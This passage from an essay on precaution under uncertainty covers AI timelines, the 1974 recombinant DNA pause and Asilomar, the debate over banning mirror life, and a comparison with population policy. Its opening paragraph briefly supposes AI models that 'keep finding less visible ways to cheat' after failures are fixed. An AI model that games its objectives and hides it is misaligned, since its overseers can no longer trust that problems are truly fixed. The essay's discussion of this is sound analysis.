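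Many experts still expect a longer wait. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by about 2050, assuming that this happens this century. The institute has also said that its experts seem to be underestimating progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly. Rather than restrict the technology in advance, they would make society more resilient by strengthening computer security, reporting incidents and helping people to recover from failures. They warn that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and make a failure at one of them more damaging. Resilience is useful even if the danger turns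 out to be small, so a funder can support it without first deciding which forecast is right. A long pause in training is harder to justify under the same uncertainty, because it could delay useful medicines and tools for little benefit. How well engineers fix failures over the next few years should help to decide between Ng and Christiano. If each kind of failure stays fixed in more capable models, the comparison with aviation will look right. If the models keep finding less visible ways to cheat, the case for slowing down will be much stronger.

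## Biotechnology: from the 1974 research pause to mirror life

Biologists have already tried the kind of pause that some people now want for AI. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species into what is called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. No one had fallen ill, and biologists could not say how likely such an infection was.

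### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other would have made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

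Seven months later, Paul Berg and his co-organisers gathered roughly 150 scientists and a few lawyers at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. The required facilities ranged from an ordinary laboratory for the lowest-risk experiments to sealed rooms for the highest-risk ones. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The rules banned a few kinds of experiment.

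Most of the evidence that followed was reassuring. In one government test, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special approval.

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a model of reversible precaution. Scientists paused certain experiments for a few months, learned more, and then loosened the rules, broadly in line with the theory of option value. Critics see it as a damaging false alarm. *Mirror Life*, an essay on a science-blogging site, relays the argument that worst-case fears about recombinant DNA and later technologies repeatedly led to calls for bans, but that the technologies brought benefits without the predicted disasters. The rules did hinder useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying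 to make bacteria produce human insulin had to do its experiments at Porton Down, a British defence site, because it had no secure enough laboratory at home.

The critics are probably right that the danger was overstated. Far more laboratories used the technique after NIH relaxed its rules, and the feared epidemic still didn't happen, so strict containment can't have been what prevented it. But nobody could have known this in 1974 without doing the tests, and finding out delayed the field only modestly. Diabetics were using insulin made by bacteria by 1982.

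A more serious complaint is about what the meeting left out. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), says technical questions dominated and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. By his account, the scientists began drafting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and no voluntary rule for American grant-holders could have stopped it.

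The public soon took part anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents studied the matter and let the work resume with a few extra precautions, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from consulting the public than many of them thought.

### What mirror life is

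Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. None exists, and evolution couldn't produce one in small steps, because all the parts would have to switch at once. Chemists do make individual mirror molecules, some of which may become drugs that last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down.

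Ornes reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total. John Glass, a biologist who attended, recalls that no expert on immunity or infectious disease was there. Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that a mirror organism might be immune to attack by normal life, but nobody had examined the idea because it seemed too remote.

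Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to examine the risks of mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also paid for early AI safety research. In 2022 he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear what he had missed. Relman couldn't reassure him, and neither could the other specialists Relman asked. A larger group, including people who had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, then set out to disprove the claim that such cells would threaten humanity. They failed, and in December 2024 they published a warning.

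### The warning of December 2024

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that mirror molecules would often go unrecognised. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail for the same reason. The paper could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. It calls its analysis "necessarily uncertain", and most of the 38 scientists involved were sceptical at first.

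The scientists who warned about mirror life judged that creating it was at least a decade away. Doing it within ten years would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, according to Hunt (2024), in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life*. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning, cites cost estimates of $500 million to $1 billion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Many governments and a few individuals could afford that.

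Adamala and colleagues asked researchers not to create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They included organisms designed not to survive outside a laboratory, because accidents happen and someone else could repeat the work without the safeguards. They asked funders not to pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and proposed controls on making complete sets of an organism's mirror parts. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror drugs, and thought that much of the research on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue.

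### Conferences, reports and funders

Many organisations have since taken up the request. Participants at a February 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. More than 150 experts discussed the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, according to Particle News. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror organisms, while Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

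In 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, urged the United States to work with China in particular and to commit publicly to never making mirror life. It advised against secrecy, which could lead each country to suspect the others of building a weapon. An international conference on mirror life followed in Singapore on 28 September, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. One backer of the campaign, the charity Founders Pledge, had hoped it would build agreement on a narrower and more immediate ban on making mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins (*High-Impact Grantees Funded by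 Our Community*).

This activity adds less evidence than it seems to, because agreement among bodies that rely on the same technical report does not independently confirm it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund helped to organise the Singapore conference and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025. RAND's researchers took the scientists' assessment of the danger as a reason to plan and did not test it. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Geneva foundation GESDA, observes that philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk have been closely associated with the recent warnings, whereas mainstream public funders paid for the early research on mirror biology. None of this makes the biology wrong.

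### Scientists who disagree

The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), he points out that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. His group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein, and has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He fears that worry about a hypothetical organism will block research that could produce useful drugs.

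Zhu's evidence supports the view that the danger is distant, which the scientists who issued the warning share, but it doesn't show that early limits are pointless. If his estimate is right, a ban on creating mirror organisms would restrict almost no current research, and it will be easier to agree on now than after companies have invested in the work, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He told Scientific American, for *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage", and he told Ornes that he ranks them about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Other critics note that some sugars on the surfaces of microbes already occur in both forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. According to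 kz24.news, British government advisers say that a mirror structure might help a bacterium hide but might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells.

Some of this disagreement can be tested. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that researchers could check how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without bringing anyone closer to a mirror organism. Speakers at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) said that important evidence was missing, and one thought it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk. The immune experiments would be a good use of a fairly small grant. If immune systems recognised most mirror molecules, the warning would be much weaker. The experiments would reveal much less about how a whole organism would fare in a lake or a field, so part of the uncertainty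 will remain unless someone builds one.

Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, would draw it at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants one because it could make candidate drugs much faster than chemists can. Ellington's view is more complicated than his list suggests, since the National Academies name him as the speaker who said that the ribosome might be a red line.

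A rough calculation shows why a ban on mirror organisms is easier to defend than a ban on mirror ribosomes. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that creating mirror bacteria would lead to human extinction. That is 830,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so creating the bacteria would be worthwhile only if they saved more lives than that, over and above what other methods could save. Adamala and colleagues see only limited benefits, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. Now suppose that banning mirror ribosomes too would lower the chance of extinction by a further one in 100,000. That would save 83,000 lives on average. If mirror ribosomes made drugs that save 5,000 people a year available 17 years sooner, allowing them would save slightly more, 85,000. Esvelt, who also counts everyone who might live later, would favour the ban even if it reduced the chance of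 extinction by much less.

### How population compares

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life now | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | none, since the experiments were already possible | probably 10 to 30 years | decades |
| Can people undo a mistake? | restraint yes; an escape perhaps not | restraint yes; an escape probably not | most hardship yes; lost species and unwanted sterilisations often not |
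| Who has to cooperate | a small number of laboratories, mostly on public grants | few now, more as costs fall | hundreds of millions of couples |
| Cost of abstaining | low for months, high for decades | low for organisms, perhaps high for ribosomes | very high for people who want children |
| Warning signs | tests on animals and weakened bacteria | technical progress is visible, but harm may appear too late | births and harvests change gradually |

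Population policy and mirror life both have long lead times, but the resemblance mostly ends there.

A ban on mirror life becomes harder to maintain as more countries become able to create it. Suppose each of these countries has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the agreement over some period. The chance that at least one does so is about 22 per cent with twelve countries and about 64 per cent with fifty. One failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so countries have to reach an agreement while the work is still difficult and expensive enough that few can do it. Limiting population growth does not require such near-perfect compliance, although China's officials demanded something close to it. If one couple in fifty has a larger family than the government would like, the total population hardly changes.

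Abstaining also requires different sacrifices from different people. Biologists who agree not to build a mirror bacterium give up one research project among many. Some of the scientists who issued the warning had wanted to do that research, and Ireland reports that the group does not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. A limit on births takes something central to people's lives from women who had no part in the decision. The recombinant DNA pause is therefore no precedent for compulsory population control, even though both began with warnings from scientists.

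Overpopulation's clearest advantage over mirror life, as a risk to manage, is that it gives early warning. Kalra and colleagues argue that adjusting policy as evidence arrives offers little protection against mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Demographers can see a change in fertility decades before its full effect on population size, so adjusting policy in stages can work for population.

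Some irreversible damage linked to population, such as the loss of an aquifer or a rare species' last forest, calls for a firm limit set in advance. In such places a government usually deals with a limited number of landowners, companies or well-drillers, and can pay them to stop. Protecting a particular forest or aquifer before the damage is certain is much more like the agreement on mirror life than a national birth target is.
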